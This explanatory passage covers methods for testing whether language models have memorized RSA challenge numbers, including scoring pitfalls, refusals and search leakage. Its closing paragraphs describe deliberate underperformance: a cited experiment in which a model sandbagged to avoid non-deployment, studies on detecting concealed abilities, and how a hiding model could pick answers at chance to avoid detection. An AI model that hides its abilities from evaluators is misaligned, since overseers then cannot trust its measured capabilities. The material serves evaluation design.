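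RSA-270 begins with 2 and RSA-896 with 4, so a model could pass this test by remembering only the first digit. A harder version would add a number that resembles RSA-270. The next-prime method can produce one that matches about the first 133 of the 270 digits, so the model would need to remember some of the later digits to tell the two apart.

If the model gives wrong answers, the researcher can show it the product instead of the factors. A model that then answers correctly probably knows the number but can't reliably multiply two 135-digit factors.

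Results for 270 digits don't carry over directly to 617. If each group of three digits is equally likely to go wrong, a model that recites 270 digits correctly 90 per cent of the time would recite 617 correctly about 79 per cent of the time. A success rate of 50 per cent would fall to about 20 per cent. The real drop could be larger, because a model has more chances to skip or repeat digits in a longer number.

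Some evidence suggests that a text's length doesn't make each part of it harder to recall. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared sequences of different lengths that occurred equally often in the training data. With prompts of the same length, a model with 6 billion parameters reproduced the next 50 tokens about as often for long sequences as for short ones. But 50 tokens are less than a quarter of RSA-2048, and the comparison doesn't show how often a model would reproduce the whole number.

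The numbers also differ in how often they appear in training data. Programmers had much less reason to copy RSA-270 into their code than RSA-2048, so a model might know RSA-2048 better. Failing with RSA-270 wouldn't show that the model would fail with RSA-2048.

Recall is easier to compare across lengths than the full check because it requires no factors. A researcher could ask a model for all 54 numbers on Wikipedia's list and see how the share it recites perfectly changes with length. RSA-500 and RSA-617 would be better guides to RSA-2048 than any number factored in 2026.

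### Misleading results

A model may refuse to recite a number it knows. When Kotawala added a one-line instruction that discouraged answers, two Claude models went from answering every question about the stock market to answering almost none, even though their weights hadn't changed. The researcher should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

It also helps to ask for a challenge number that never existed, such as "RSA-1792". In a similar test with invented financial series, three Claude models refused all 180 requests, while five models from other companies gave a figure in 295 of 300 cases. If a model readily writes hundreds of digits for RSA-1792, its willingness to write 617 for RSA-2048 doesn't show that it knows the number, and one has to check whether the digits are correct.

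A model that has memorized every digit of RSA-2048 may still fail to recite it because it makes mistakes when writing long numbers. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* tested 11 models on copying lists of 28-digit numbers from the prompt into program code. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied 100 numbers, or 2,800 digits, perfectly in every run, but six of the models never copied all 100 correctly. No model ever copied 300 numbers perfectly. Before testing recall, the researcher should ask the model to copy a random 617-digit number from the prompt, to check that it can reproduce a number as long as RSA-2048.

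Formatting can cause scoring errors too. A program that compares answers with RSA-2048 should ignore spaces, commas and line breaks, as well as digits that aren't part of the answer, such as line numbers or the "617" in "617 digits". The researcher should also check whether a length limit cut off the answer or the model shortened the number with an ellipsis.

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with remembering a number that it has looked up. A commercial service might run a search even when the researcher believes that search is off. The recent factorizations can help detect this. If a model whose training data ends before September 2026 writes out the factors of RSA-270, it must have got them from outside that data. If it doesn't produce them, that is weaker evidence that search is off, because the service may search for some questions and not others. The surest precaution is to run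 an open model on a computer with no network connection.

A model might also hide its knowledge on purpose. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper about research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it had without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers supplied both the goal and the warning, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would do this unprompted.

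A model that was waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 would have a reason to hide which digits it knows, because an evaluator could use that information to build a better look-alike. Detecting such a model may be difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that concealed their abilities and another team tried to identify them. Methods based only on the models' answers missed some of these models and wrongly flagged many honest ones. Methods that examined the models' internals worked better but also had weaknesses.

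In the test with pairs, a model that tried to hide its knowledge by usually picking the other number could be detected. Picking RSA-2048 in only 30 of 100 pairs would be as strong a sign of recognition as picking it in 70. A more careful model would pick it in about 50, and its choices alone would not show whether it recognized the number.
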